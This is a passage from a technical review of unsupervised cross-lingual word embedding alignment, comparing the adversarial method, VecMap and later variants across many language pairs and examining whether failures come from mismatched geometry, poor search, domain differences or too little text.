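Most of these tests used Wikipedia's closely matched editions. Artetxe and colleagues instead tried the method on vectors from web pages and news, counting any run above 5 per cent as a success. With its default settings, it succeeded in only three of ten runs for English and Italian, and its best run for English and Finnish reached 1.6 per cent. VecMap succeeded in all ten runs for every pair they tested, averaging 48.1 per cent for Italian and 32.6 per cent for Finnish. But VecMap also did better with Wikipedia text. *On the Robustness of Unsupervised and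 Semi-supervised Cross-lingual Word Embedding Learning* (2019) reports that it averaged 31.2 per cent on Wikipedia and 4.3 per cent on social media.

### English with six more languages

Søgaard and colleagues suspected that the original choice of languages had made the adversarial method look more general than it was. Apart from Esperanto, those languages either use few endings or form words in fairly simple ways. All but French also mark grammatical relations mainly on dependent words, for instance with a case ending on the object of a verb. Søgaard and colleagues added six languages that have richer word formation or mark these relations differently, and kept the method, the type of vectors and the test procedure the same.

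| Pair | P@1 (%), 300 dimensions | P@1 (%), 40 dimensions | Eigenvalue difference Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.89 | 50.33 | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.83 | 20.11 | 2.56 |
| English–Turkish | 32.71 | 22.03 | 3.14 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.06 | 21.81 | 3.27 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.62 | not reported | 3.98 |
| English–Greek | 0.07 | 24.17 | 5.01 |
| English–Estonian | 0.00 | 13.53 | 6.61 |
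| English–Finnish | 0.09 | 15.33 | 7.33 |

Inducing a dictionary without translations failed outright for Greek, Estonian and Finnish. Repeating the experiment with a larger Finnish corpus of 1.7 billion words still gave a P@1 of 0.0.

Søgaard and colleagues attribute the failures to grammar. Hungarian, Polish and Turkish mark relations mainly on dependents, while Estonian and Finnish mix two systems and Greek marks both the dependent and the word it depends on. This fits the six new languages but not French, which also has mixed marking but scored above 80 per cent. They suggest that French is an exception because its word formation is fairly simple. Having many endings is not enough to cause failure, since Hungarian has more than ten cases, as Finnish does. Estonian and Finnish vectors also align well with each other, so the failure is specific to pairing them with English.

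The near-zero scores also depend on chance. When Søgaard and colleagues changed the random starting values, about one run in ten for Estonian, Finnish and Greek scored as well as Turkish. The vectors were the same in every run, so their shapes must have contained enough information to succeed, and the failed runs on these three pairs were partly failures of search. The results with shorter vectors also suggest this. Cutting the vectors to 40 numbers discards information and lowered every score that had been good, but it raised all three near-zero scores to between 13 and 25 per cent. Søgaard and colleagues suspect that the longer vectors fit rare peculiarities of each language, which then interfere with matching the two languages.

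### A measure of mismatch

Søgaard and colleagues wanted to know whether the spaces of two languages differ more in shape when dictionary induction fails for that pair. They could not tell by checking whether the two networks of nearest-neighbour links were identical, because even English and Spanish usually failed that test. The ten most frequent English nouns and their German translations failed it too, so they devised a graded measure.

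Let A be the matrix that has a 1 wherever two words have a link and a 0 elsewhere, and let D be the diagonal matrix that holds each word's number of links. The matrix L = D − A is the network's Laplacian. Its eigenvalues summarise how the network hangs together, and they do not depend on the order in which one lists the words. For two networks with eigenvalues λ₁ᵢ and λ₂ᵢ, in descending order, the measure is

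Δ = Σ (λ₁ᵢ − λ₂ᵢ)², summed over i = 1, …, k.

For each of the two networks, k is first calculated as the smallest number of eigenvalues that make up more than 90 per cent of its eigenvalue total. The smaller of the two values is used as the cutoff.

For example, suppose three words form a chain in one language and a triangle in the other, with each word linked to both others. The eigenvalues are 3, 1 and 0 for the chain and 3, 3 and 0 for the triangle. Both networks need two eigenvalues to pass 90 per cent, so Δ = (3 − 3)² + (1 − 3)² = 4. Identical networks always give Δ = 0, but different networks can too, because they can have the same eigenvalues.

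Across the eight pairs in the table, the correlation between Δ and P@1 is about −0.89, so pairs with larger differences tend to score lower. This is good evidence that mismatched shapes make the method more likely to fail, but weaker evidence that they make alignment impossible, given the runs that succeeded. With only eight pairs, three of which score practically zero, the correlation can be high without establishing much about the cases in between. Each Δ also comes from networks of only ten words and their known translations.

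Dubossarsky, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *The Secret is in the Spectra*, repeated the comparison on several hundred pairs and found that other measures predicted translation accuracy better. One of them compares how the variance of each space spreads over its directions, without using neighbour links. It sums the squared differences between the logarithms of the two embedding matrices' singular values, matched from largest to smallest. Adding the typological distance between the languages improved the predictions further, so differences in grammar carry some information about failure that these geometric measures miss.

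### Fifteen languages without English

VecMap's perfect record did not hold in a wider test. Vulić and colleagues ran it on 15 languages from many families, excluding English, and translated from each language into every other, for a total of 210 directed pairs. They scored the results by MRR, averaged over five runs, and counted a pair as a failure only if all five runs scored close to zero. By that standard, 87 of the 210 pairs (41 per cent) failed.

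The failures are concentrated in a few languages. All 14 pairs from Korean and all 14 from Thai failed, and the full results show that translation into these two languages also failed from every other language. These pairs make up 54 of the 87 failures. From Basque 10 pairs failed and from Indonesian 7, but from Catalan and Hebrew only 2 each. Pairs between Basque and the 12 languages other than Korean and Thai, in either direction, account for another 16 failures. Among those 12 languages, only 17 of 132 pairs failed.

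Vulić and colleagues conclude that the spaces have similar enough shapes only when both the languages and the subjects of the texts are similar. They note that Korean, Thai and Basque are the furthest from the rest of the sample in ancestry and word structure. A few hundred known translation pairs were enough to fix every failed case.

### How well "distance" describes the pattern

Distance between languages is a reasonable rough guide to whether the methods succeed: both handle English with Spanish easily, and both fail on English with Thai. But the individual results in the study by Vulić and colleagues fit it badly. Hebrew is the only Afro-Asiatic language in the sample, just as Basque is the only one without known relatives, yet Hebrew failed only with Korean and Thai, and its MRR with Hungarian was 0.318. Finnish did almost as well with Norwegian (0.395), which belongs to another family,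 as with its relative Hungarian (0.411).

Estonian and Finnish provide a closer comparison, because they are near relatives with similar grammar and should be about equally distant from any third language. The MRR was 0.162 for Finnish to Turkish and 0.230 for Finnish to Indonesian, but only 0.002 for Estonian to Turkish and 0.000 for Estonian to Indonesian. Distance from Turkish or Indonesian probably did not cause this difference.

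Chinese is the hardest case to explain by distance. Li, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, ran both methods on the same Wikipedia vectors for English and four Asian languages, along with a modified VecMap of their own. The table gives P@1 in per cent.

| Direction | Adversarial method | VecMap | Modified VecMap |
|---|---|---|---|
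| English to Chinese | 34.93 | 0.07 | 37.33 |
| Chinese to English | 32.33 | 0 | 35.27 |
| English to Japanese | 0.06 | 1.03 | 48.87 |
| Japanese to English | 5.09 | 32.67 | 33.08 |
| English to Vietnamese | 0 | 0.73 | 47.60 |
| Vietnamese to English | 0 | 0.73 | 55.53 |
| English to Thai | 0 | 0 | 21.60 |
| Thai to English | 0 | 0.07 | 13.64 |

VecMap is usually the more reliable method, but it fails completely on Chinese, while the older method gets about a third of the words right. *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces* (2019) reports the same contrast from English to Chinese, with 0.0 per cent for VecMap and 32.5 per cent for the older method, although VecMap did better from English to Russian. The distance between English and Chinese is the same for both methods, so it alone cannot explain why only VecMap fails.

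The scores for English and Japanese were 1 per cent in one direction and 33 per cent in the other, which a mismatch in shape doesn't readily explain. If a rotation fits English badly onto Japanese, its inverse fits Japanese equally badly onto English. The test words and candidates also differ between the two directions, but one would expect that alone to produce a much smaller gap. The size of the gap suggests that the search found a good map in one direction and missed it in the other.

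Li and colleagues traced VecMap's failures to its first dictionary, which was too poor for the self-learning loop to improve. The cause varied by language. A single direction accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in the Japanese vectors and 49 per cent in the Chinese ones, compared with 4 to 7 per cent in English and four other European languages. Nearly all Japanese words therefore pointed the same way, with an average cosine of 0.99 between any two. When all words are almost equally similar to each other, their sorted similarity profiles do little to distinguish them.

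Their modified version deletes this dominant direction. It also starts with 50-dimensional vectors, whose spaces are more similar in shape, and uses the resulting dictionary to start again with 100, 200 and finally 300 dimensions. Deleting the direction was enough for Chinese and Japanese. Thai needed only the gradual increase in dimensions, while Vietnamese needed both. All four languages are distant from English, but VecMap's problem with Chinese and Japanese came largely from a peculiarity of one set of vectors, and deleting the direction fixed it without any translations.

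*Multi-SimLex* (Vulić, Ponti and colleagues, 2020) applied VecMap to all 66 pairings of 12 languages. It used a different score, the correlation between the cosines of word pairs across two languages and people's ratings of how similar the words are. Most of the vectors came from a web crawl as well as Wikipedia. With these, Mandarin Chinese aligned well with English (0.57) and Spanish (0.55), but hardly at all with Russian (0.03) or Finnish (0.05). Russian and Finnish aligned well with each other (0.48), although they are unrelated.

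Some of the failures involved related languages. Mandarin and Yue Chinese, the group that includes Cantonese, had a correlation of 0.004, as did English and Welsh, which are both Indo-European. There was little Yue text to train on, and the researchers judge that a shortage of text is a bigger obstacle in their data than differences between languages. They think grammar also plays a role, because Mandarin, which has very few word endings, did worst with languages that have many, including some with plenty of text.

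## Whether the shared structure is missing or only hard to find

Unpaired alignment requires finding both which words match and which rotation maps one space onto the other. Procrustes analysis computes the best rotation from known matches, and a standard algorithm computes the best one-to-one matching from a known rotation, in time that grows with the cube of the number of words. *Aligning Embeddings and Geometric Random Graphs* (Even, Ganassali and colleagues, 2024) shows that finding both together is a quadratic assignment problem, which no known algorithm solves quickly in every case. A run may therefore fail even when a good alignment exists.

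### Searching among matchings

One can score a matching by taking, for every pair of words, the difference between their distance in one language and the distance between their proposed translations in the other, then summing the squared differences. The best matching has the lowest total. Trying every matching is impractical. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, report that Gurobi, a commercial solver, failed on problems with fewer than 30 items.

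Practical methods instead improve a rough guess step by step. They can get stuck at a local optimum, a matching that is better than every similar one but not the best overall. Suppose *cold*, *cool*, *warm* and *hot* lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3.5, and their Spanish translations lie at the same positions. The correct matching has a total of 0. The reversed matching, which pairs *cold* with the Spanish for "hot" and so on, has a total of 1, and swapping any two of its translations raises the total to at least 4. A search that makes one swap at a time will therefore stop if it reaches the reversed matching, even though every translation in it is wrong. Schnaus and colleagues reduce this risk by starting from 100 random matchings and keeping the best result.

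A search can't identify the right matching when several fit equally well, as with the corners of an equilateral triangle. Suppose *red*, *green* and *blue* form such a triangle in both languages, with sides of length 2, and a fourth word, *blood*, is at distance 1 from *red*, 2.65 from *blue* and 3 from *green*. *Blood* is the only word with no neighbour at distance 2, so it has to match its own translation, and its distances to the colours then determine how they match. Only one of the 24 possible matchings has a total of 0. But exchanging *green* and *blue* raises the total by only 0.25, so a small difference between the languages can make the wrong matching fit better than the right one. This would happen if the distances from *blood* in Spanish were 2.85 to blue and 2.8 to green.

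### How much mismatch a search can tolerate

If two spaces had exactly the same shape, finding the map would usually be easy. Cao and Zhao (2021), in *Word Embedding Transformation for Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Lexicon Induction*, write this case as X = PZO, where X and Z hold the two languages' embeddings, P shuffles the rows and O is a rotation. If Z has the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, then

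X = (PU) S (VᵀO).

The two spaces have the same singular values, so their directions of greatest variation match in order of how much variation each has. Describing each space in terms of its own directions removes the unknown rotation. The only remaining unknowns are the sign of each coordinate and the order of any directions with equal variation. Comparing the sorted coordinates could normally settle the signs.

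Real spaces are far from this ideal. After this step, the average cosine similarity between true translations was only 0.09 for English and Spanish and 0.08 for English and Chinese. The search is hard partly because the spaces differ in shape, so a shared structure that is hard to find is usually also imperfect.

Even and colleagues study this intermediate case mathematically. They draw n random points in d dimensions, rotate and shuffle a copy, and add random noise to every coordinate. They prove that the best-fitting answer gets almost every match right once the noise is small, provided that d is at least twice the logarithm of n, as it is for 20,000 words in 300 dimensions, and that n is much larger than d. They can prove the same for their own fast algorithm only when the noise is much weaker, shrinking as a power of the number of points. Between these two noise levels, the correct matching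 is recoverable in principle, but the algorithm is not guaranteed to find it. Differences between languages are less random than this noise. For example, Spanish uses *dedo* for both fingers and toes in every text, which shifts a whole group of related words together.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, ask how much two languages need to have in common. Their eventual aim is to translate the communication of whales, so they do not assume that the two sets of texts cover the same topics. In one of their models, each language describes a network of facts, such as which animals eat which, and each sentence states one link. Suppose *siarc* occurs twice in one Welsh sentence, and *sharks* is the only English word that does so. The two words probably match, and one can then match the words that occur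 alongside them. The model's learner picks the translation that makes the Welsh sentences most plausible in English. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with 99 per cent probability, its error rate is at most a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m).

Here n and r are the numbers of things in the English and Welsh networks, d is the average number of links per thing, m is the number of Welsh sentences, and α measures how far the networks agree, from 0 to 1. The second term vanishes as the amount of text grows, but the first stays because ambiguities like the one among the three colours can remain however much text there is. If the agreement halves, each thing needs four times as many links to keep the first term the same.

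The formula distinguishes two causes of failure, a lack of common structure and a lack of text. A poor search is a third possible cause, but the formula does not account for the computing needed to find the most plausible translation. The random networks are also too simple to show whether English and Finnish have enough in common, so the answer has to come from experiments.

### What a few known translations change

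If no good map exists between two spaces, a seed dictionary should be of little use for translating other words.

Søgaard and colleagues used words spelled the same in both vocabularies as seeds, which requires no translator. Some of these seeds are wrong, because words, especially short ones, can look alike and mean different things. They then ran the same Procrustes refinement that follows the adversarial stage. P@1 rose from 0.00 to 31.45 per cent for English and Estonian, from 0.09 to 28.01 for English and Finnish, and from 0.07 to 42.96 for English and Greek. Pairs that had already worked gained much less, with 0.7 points for English and Spanish and 6.5 for English and Turkish. The embeddings were the same with and without the seeds, so the spaces of the three failed pairs did share usable structure. Estonian and Finnish did worse with the seeds (24.35 per cent) than without them (29.62),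 so a seeded score is not always the best that the two spaces allow.

VecMap had failed on 87 of 210 language pairs when it started from its own first guess at word translations. Vulić and colleagues replaced that guess with 500 or 1,000 known word translations, called seeds, and then ran a self-learning loop that keeps only mutual nearest neighbours. With seeds, none of the 210 language pairs failed. The table gives the MRR for some of the pairs that had failed without them.

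| Direction | No seeds | 500 seeds | 1,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean to Turkish | 0.000 | 0.264 | 0.279 |
| Norwegian to Basque | 0.000 | 0.266 | 0.300 |
| Georgian to Finnish | 0.004 | 0.285 | 0.306 |
| Finnish to Korean | 0.000 | 0.192 | 0.211 |
| Turkish to Thai | 0.000 | 0.109 | 0.137 |

Most of this improvement came from self-learning rather than from the seeds alone. From Bulgarian to Basque, VecMap's MRR was 0.005 without seeds. A map fitted to 1,000 seeds scored 0.070, and self-learning raised that to 0.279. Self-learning receives no further translations, so the rest of the gain must come from the way the two spaces correspond.

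Seeded runs also beat unseeded ones on all the pairs that had worked without seeds. From Bulgarian to Finnish, the MRR was 0.096 without seeds and 0.361 with 1,000. The unseeded figure averages five runs, so it may combine successful and failed runs. Partial success can therefore also understate how well two spaces match.

Li and colleagues found that even fewer seeds are enough for English paired with Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese and Thai. With between 74 and 154 known pairs, VecMap reached the highest accuracy it achieved with any seed dictionary. They also scored first dictionaries by the average cosine between each proposed translation and the correct one. Self-learning succeeded only above a threshold score, and VecMap's own first guess fell below it for the distant pairs. One reason is that VecMap bases this guess on lists of only the most frequent words in each language, and in distant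 pairs more of these words have no translation on the other list.

### Unpaired methods that reach the same map

If the map exists, a better unpaired method should be able to find it. About one in ten of the restarts by Søgaard and colleagues worked for Estonian, Finnish and Greek, which suggests that the map exists for these languages but is hard to find.

The English–Finnish result of 15.33 per cent with 40 dimensions is harder to interpret, because shortening the vectors changes the spaces as well as the search. It is good evidence that the two languages share their main directions of variation, but weaker evidence about the other 260 dimensions.

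Li and colleagues' gradual method avoids this difficulty by returning to 300 dimensions at the end. For English to Vietnamese, accuracy was 0.13 per cent with 50 dimensions, 0.87 with 100, 2.60 with 200 and 47.6 with 300. The 200-dimensional stage began with a dictionary whose average cosine was 0.15, just below the threshold of 0.17. It still translated frequent words well enough to produce a dictionary with an average cosine of 0.58 for the final stage, far above the 0.15 needed there. A small improvement in the starting point can therefore turn complete failure into a good result.

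Cao and Zhao instead rotate each space to align with its own directions of greatest variation, rescale these directions so that their sizes match across the two languages, and then run VecMap. The table compares both unpaired methods with VecMap started from a seed dictionary. All figures are P@1 in per cent, on the same kind of Wikipedia vectors.

| Direction | VecMap with seeds | Li and colleagues, no seeds | Cao and Zhao, no seeds |
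|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 37.07 | 37.33 | 39.47 |
| Chinese to English | 35.20 | 35.27 | 40.60 |
| English to Japanese | 49.01 | 48.87 | 51.75 |
| Japanese to English | 33.36 | 33.08 | 33.77 |
| English to Vietnamese | 47.13 | 47.60 | 46.40 |
| Vietnamese to English | 57.80 | 55.53 | 53.73 |
| English to Thai | 24.20 | 21.60 | 23.67 |
| Thai to English | 17.76 | 13.64 | 18.64 |

Both unpaired methods come within about five points of the seeded result in every direction, and sometimes exceed it. For these languages, then, the zeros from VecMap and the adversarial method were almost entirely failures to find a map that exists. The map is still poor for Thai. Cao and Zhao also rescale the spaces first to make them more alike, so their success is not evidence that a rotation alone can align the original spaces.

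Wang (2023), in *Accessing Higher Dimensions for Unsupervised Word Translation*, uses no embeddings. His program, coocmap, works directly on a table for each language of how often each of the 5,000 most frequent words occurs near each of the others. It takes square roots of the counts and normalises the rows. As in VecMap, it builds a first dictionary from sorted similarity profiles. It uses this dictionary to put the columns of the two tables in the same order, so that the rows can be compared. It then pairs the most similar rows to form the next dictionary, and repeats.

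On proceedings of the European Parliament, coocmap passed 50 per cent P@1 with 20 megabytes of text per language for English and Hungarian, and with 80 megabytes for English and Finnish. On Wikipedia, it needed 50 megabytes per language for English and Chinese. VecMap never worked on the two parliamentary pairs with standard 300-dimensional fastText vectors, although it worked for English and Hungarian with 100 dimensions. Wang also started coocmap from the correct dictionary. This didn't change its accuracy once there was enough text for it to work reliably, so a better starting point would not have removed the remaining errors.

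These were favourable conditions. The parliamentary texts are translations of one another, although Wang shuffled them, and choosing among 5,000 words is easier than choosing among 200,000. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that differences in grammar completely hide the correspondence between English and Finnish. It is evidence about the texts more than about the embeddings, because coocmap uses information that 300-dimensional vectors discard or obscure. Two models might therefore fail to align even though their training texts share a great deal of structure. Coocmap did fail to match English Wikipedia with Finnish or Hungarian parliamentary text, though the small amount of parliamentary text (300 megabytes of Finnish and 90 of Hungarian) may have contributed.

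Aligning sentence embeddings within a single language is similarly sensitive to chance. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec 15 times between two related English models, and 14 runs reached 80 per cent accuracy. Between two unrelated models, only 3 of 15 did. Each run had a fixed amount of training, so some of the other 12 might have succeeded with more, but the three successes show that a good translation exists.

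Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaces vec2vec's adversarial training with an explicit search. The two models embed different sentences, so no point has an exact partner. Dar instead groups each model's embeddings into clusters and matches the cluster centres across models by comparing how similar each model's centres are to one another, keeping the best of 30 attempts. Any single matching may be wrong, so he repeats this several times and combines the results. He then uses each embedding's similarities to the matched centres to find approximate pairs, fits a map to them with Procrustes analysis, and refines it over further rounds. Dar reports that this matches or exceeds vec2vec's accuracy, is much more stable, and needs 60,000 embeddings where vec2vec used 2 million. The resulting map is linear and close to a rotation, so for these English models vec2vec's instability came mainly from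 its search method.

### What remains when the search is easy

Even with many seed pairs, some languages align much less well than others. With 5,000 known translation pairs and their best overall method, Vulić and colleagues obtained an average MRR of 0.356 from Norwegian into the other 14 languages, 0.251 from Korean, 0.244 from Basque and 0.148 from Thai. Self-learning did not help Thai, which scored 0.154 without it. With so many seed pairs, a poor starting point is unlikely to explain these differences. They could instead come from the test dictionaries, from poor vectors, or from a real difference in the shape of the languages' vector spaces.

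The dictionaries lower the scores because they omit some correct translations. Vulić and colleagues built theirs automatically from PanLex, a large multilingual database, and accepted only one translation per word. Li and colleagues, who used a different dictionary, had an expert check 200 supposed errors from English to Chinese. Of these, 25.5 per cent were correct translations that the dictionary lacked, another 18.5 per cent were close in meaning, and 17 per cent involved proper nouns. Only 25 per cent were plain errors such as antonyms. If a quarter of all the errors on the test words were correct translations, the English to Chinese score would rise from 37 per cent to about 53.

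This could explain the gap between Thai and Norwegian only if the Thai dictionaries were much worse than the Norwegian ones, which none of these studies checked. But Thai also scores poorly on the dictionaries that Li and colleagues used, reaching at most 24.20 per cent from English even with seeds, while Vietnamese reaches 47.13 per cent. A defect in one collection of dictionaries is therefore not enough to explain the low scores.

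Poor vectors are a more serious possibility. Thai is written without spaces between words, so a program has to split the text into words before training, and its mistakes affect the embeddings. The results of Vulić and colleagues fit this explanation, because Thai scores low with every partner, including 0.179 from Bulgarian, 0.218 from Catalan and 0.168 from Finnish. They fit a difference in shape equally well, since Thai is unrelated to all the other languages in the sample. Pairing Thai with a close relative such as Lao would help distinguish the two explanations. A good score would mean the Thai vectors are sound, but a bad one could also come from poor Lao vectors.

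Li and colleagues looked for a difference in shape without running a search. They compared the similarity profiles of words with those of their correct translations and found them less alike in distant language pairs. Poor vectors could also make the profiles less alike.

Basque provides better evidence that some of the mismatch is specific to certain pairs of languages. With 5,000 seeds, the MRR was 0.441 from Basque to Catalan and 0.433 from Catalan to Norwegian, but only 0.287 from Basque to Norwegian. The Basque and Norwegian vectors both align well with Catalan, so poor quality in either set does not by itself explain why they align less well with each other. The test words differ from pair to pair, which may account for part of the drop. The rest suggests that the Basque and Norwegian embeddings differ more in shape from each other than either does from Catalan. Even so, 0.287 is far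 above the zero that VecMap scored on this pair without seeds.

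## Whether languages, corpora or training conditions cause the mismatch

Two separately trained spaces, such as those for Basque and Norwegian, can differ in shape because the languages differ, because the texts cover different subjects, or because one language had too little text to train good vectors. These causes often occur together. Many languages that are distant from English have small Wikipedias, and a few contributors may fill a small Wikipedia with the subjects that interest them. Comparing language pairs therefore can't by itself establish that differences between the languages cause the mismatch.

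### Distance between languages

The main evidence that language differences cause the mismatch is that it tends to grow as languages become more distantly related. *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces* reports this for ten language pairs, measuring the mismatch by the Gromov–Hausdorff distance. When one space is laid over the other, the Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between any point in either space and the nearest point in the other. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance is the smallest Hausdorff distance that can be obtained by rotating or reflecting one of the spaces.

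In the invented four-word spaces, a 90-degree rotation puts *cat*, *dog* and *car* exactly on their translations and leaves *autobús* 0.36 away from the nearest English word. A rotation of about 100 degrees spreads the error evenly and reduces the largest gap to 0.18, the minimum. But a reflection achieves the same minimum while putting *cat* beside *autobús* and *dog* beside *coche*. The measure compares only shapes, so a small distance doesn't guarantee that words land near their translations.

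Computing the distance exactly is impractical for thousands of words, so the paper computes a lower bound from the 5,000 most frequent words of each language. For each language, it links all words closer than a threshold, raises the threshold from zero, and records when clusters of words merge. Spaces of the same shape give the same record, so a difference between records implies a difference in shape. The table gives the resulting distances, with P@1 in per cent for the adversarial method and for a method that learns from known word pairs.

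| Pair | Distance | Adversarial | With known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French | 0.17 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Russian–Ukrainian | 0.18 | not reported | not reported |
| English–Spanish | 0.20 | 81.7 | 84.1 |
| English–Ukrainian | 0.34 | 29.1 | 38.3 |
| English–Russian | 0.44 | 44.0 | 57.9 |
| English–Swedish | 0.46 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| English–Greek | 0.47 | 37.9 | 47.6 |
| English–Hindi | 0.50 | 34.6 | 37.3 |
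| English–Korean | 0.92 | 5.1 | 37.5 |

The correlation between distance and accuracy is −0.87 for the adversarial method and −0.74 for the method with known pairs. The languages at the extremes of the table fit the idea that distant languages have different shapes, but those in the middle fit it less well. Ukrainian is closer to English than Russian is by this measure, yet it translates much worse. With known pairs, Korean does as well as Hindi, although its distance is nearly twice as large.

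Swedish is the clearest exception. It is a Germanic language like English, but its distance from English is more than twice that of French and about the same as that of Greek. The training text may be the cause. The vectors in this comparison came from Wikipedia, and *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard, 2020) notes that a bot generated most Swedish Wikipedia articles.

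### The same languages with different subjects

Søgaard and colleagues tested the effect of the text by keeping the languages fixed and changing the corpora. They used parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia, and documents about medicines, and cut each corpus to 1.1 million sentences, the size of the smallest. They paired English with Spanish, Finnish and Hungarian in every combination of the three domains.

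For Spanish, the adversarial method worked well whenever both corpora came from the same domain, but it scored close to zero when the domains differed. A word such as *resolution* is likely to appear near words about voting in a parliamentary record and near words about symptoms in a medical document, so its neighbours change with the domain even within one language.

Vulić and colleagues repeated the test with VecMap in 2019, and VecMap also succeeded only for English and Spanish within a single domain. When it started from 500 known pairs or from identically spelled words, it found good solutions in every combination. A usable map therefore existed even when the domains differed, but it was very hard to find from the shape of the embedding spaces alone.

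The successes within a domain may overstate the benefit of matching subjects. The parliamentary and medical collections consist of translated documents, so much of the English and Spanish text probably had the same content sentence by sentence. But the method also worked for Spanish on Wikipedia, where most articles are not translations, so it does not depend on translated text.

Finnish and Hungarian words were matched poorly even when the corpora came from the same domain. Søgaard and colleagues suspect there was too little text. Their Spanish results make this plausible, since cutting the Wikipedia corpora to 1.1 million sentences lowered P@1 from over 81 per cent to 46.52 per cent. But Wang later succeeded with Finnish and Hungarian parliamentary text, which suggests that the text contained enough information to match the words.

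### Too little text

In 2020 experiments, Vulić and colleagues varied the amount of training text. They trained English vectors on the full English Wikipedia and Spanish vectors on samples of the Spanish Wikipedia, ranging from 10,000 to 15 million sentences. They then aligned the two sets of vectors with VecMap, using 1,000 or 5,000 known translation pairs. To test rarer words as well, they had 900 English words from three frequency bands translated by hand.

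Accuracy for frequent words levelled off at one to two million sentences, but accuracy for rarer words kept improving until about ten million. Arabic and Japanese showed a similar pattern. Many languages have far less text than this. The Irish and Nepali Wikipedias are comparable in size to a Spanish sample of 200,000 sentences, and the Amharic and Yoruba Wikipedias to a sample of 50,000.

The length of training also matters. The researchers saved copies of the Spanish vectors during training and aligned each copy with the finished English space. Later copies aligned better, and the alignment scores had not clearly levelled off by the end. Large studies usually make the same number of passes through every corpus, so the vectors for a small corpus receive far fewer updates.

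The most direct test used English on both sides. Vulić and colleagues trained one set of vectors on the full English Wikipedia and another on a smaller amount of English text, then measured how often the map sent a word to itself. Frequent words reached a perfect score only once the smaller corpus had one million sentences, and rare words needed five million. Both sides had the same grammar and vocabulary, so the errors with smaller corpora show that too little text is enough to make two spaces mismatch.

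But a shortage of text cannot explain every failure, since the adversarial method failed for English and Finnish even with the much larger Finnish corpus. Even with full training on English and Spanish, the cosines between frequent words in one language correlated at only 0.65 with the cosines between their translations, whereas identical shapes would give 1.

### Spanish under the conditions of Basque

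Vulić and colleagues tested how much of a language's disadvantage comes from its text by putting better-supplied languages under the same conditions as worse-supplied ones. They compared how well Spanish and Basque each align with English, first with full Wikipedias and then with random samples of equal size. Next they matched the subjects, using only articles that exist in both languages and taking a similar amount of text from each. Finally they lemmatised the text, replacing each inflected word with its dictionary form, so that the Spanish *hablo* ("I speak") and *hablaban* ("they spoke") both become *hablar*.

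They did the same for Spanish with Quechua and Galician, and for Bengali with Tamil and Urdu. They chose languages from the same regions, hoping that their Wikipedias would cover similar topics. The table gives the first language's MRR with English minus the second's.

| Comparison | Full Wikipedias | Same size | Same size and subjects | Also lemmatised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish–Basque | 0.291 | 0.251 | 0.243 | 0.129 |
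| Spanish–Quechua | 0.506 | −0.017 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| Spanish–Galician | 0.068 | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.023 |
| Bengali–Tamil | 0.152 | 0.124 | 0.131 | 0.121 |
| Bengali–Urdu | −0.014 | −0.017 | −0.004 | 0.002 |

Vulić and colleagues conclude that differences between languages are not the main cause of mismatched shapes. The Basque results support this only in part. Matching the size and subjects of the corpora reduced the gap by 0.048, about a sixth. Lemmatising reduced it by another 0.114, but rich inflection is a property of the language, so this part of the gap is hard to attribute to training conditions.

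Lemmatising narrowed the gap by lowering the Spanish score from 0.663 to 0.533, while the Basque score fell slightly, from 0.420 to 0.404. If Basque's many word forms had caused its low score, removing them should have raised it, unless the lemmatiser's mistakes cancelled the benefit. The gap may have narrowed partly because lemmatising damaged the Spanish vectors.

The Quechua result, which seems to be the strongest support for the conclusion, shows only that a tiny corpus is enough to ruin alignment, even for Spanish. Spanish did no better than Quechua when both had the same amount of text, but that amount was only about 400,000 words, and both alignments practically failed, with scores of 0.037 for Spanish and 0.054 for Quechua. The result doesn't show whether Quechua would match Spanish if it had more text.

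In the other four comparisons, the remaining gap is almost zero for the closely related pairs (Spanish and Galician, Bengali and Urdu), but a gap persists for the unrelated pairs (Spanish and Basque, Bengali and Tamil). According to the paper's introduction, Bengali and Tamil do not differ substantially under controlled conditions, but the final scores were 0.152 and 0.031. Four comparisons are too few to establish a rule, but a larger gap between unrelated languages is what one would expect if language had an effect of its own.

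The remaining Basque gap of 0.129 could come from differences in what words mean, from a weaker lemmatiser for Basque, or from grammar that lemmatising leaves in place, such as word order. Vulić and colleagues favour differences in language structure as the explanation. A cleaner test would change one grammatical feature of a language and keep everything else the same. Other researchers have built artificial versions of English for this purpose, but Vulić and colleagues consider it infeasible to do this for every feature.

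All these tests used seeded alignment, so they do not directly explain why unpaired methods score zero.

### Learning the two spaces together

If languages were too different to share a geometry, training them together should not help much. Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings*, tested this on web pages and their translations. In one condition, they trained ordinary skip-gram vectors separately for each language, then aligned them with unpaired VecMap. In the other, they trained both languages together on the same text, using a program that learns to predict each word's neighbours and those of its counterpart in the translated sentence.

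The table gives P@1 in per cent for translation into English with plain cosine similarity, and the eigenvalue difference Δ, which is lower when the networks of neighbours are more similar. Each network contains 10,000 words, so these Δ values are not comparable with the earlier ones for ten-word networks.

| Language | Δ, separate | Δ, joint | P@1, separate | P@1, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 39.4 | 32.8 | 65.3 | 70.6 |
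| Italian | 43.9 | 26.5 | 64.1 | 71.5 |
| Spanish | 47.8 | 31.2 | 65.4 | 68.7 |
| Finnish | 115.9 | 28.9 | 26.3 | 65.2 |

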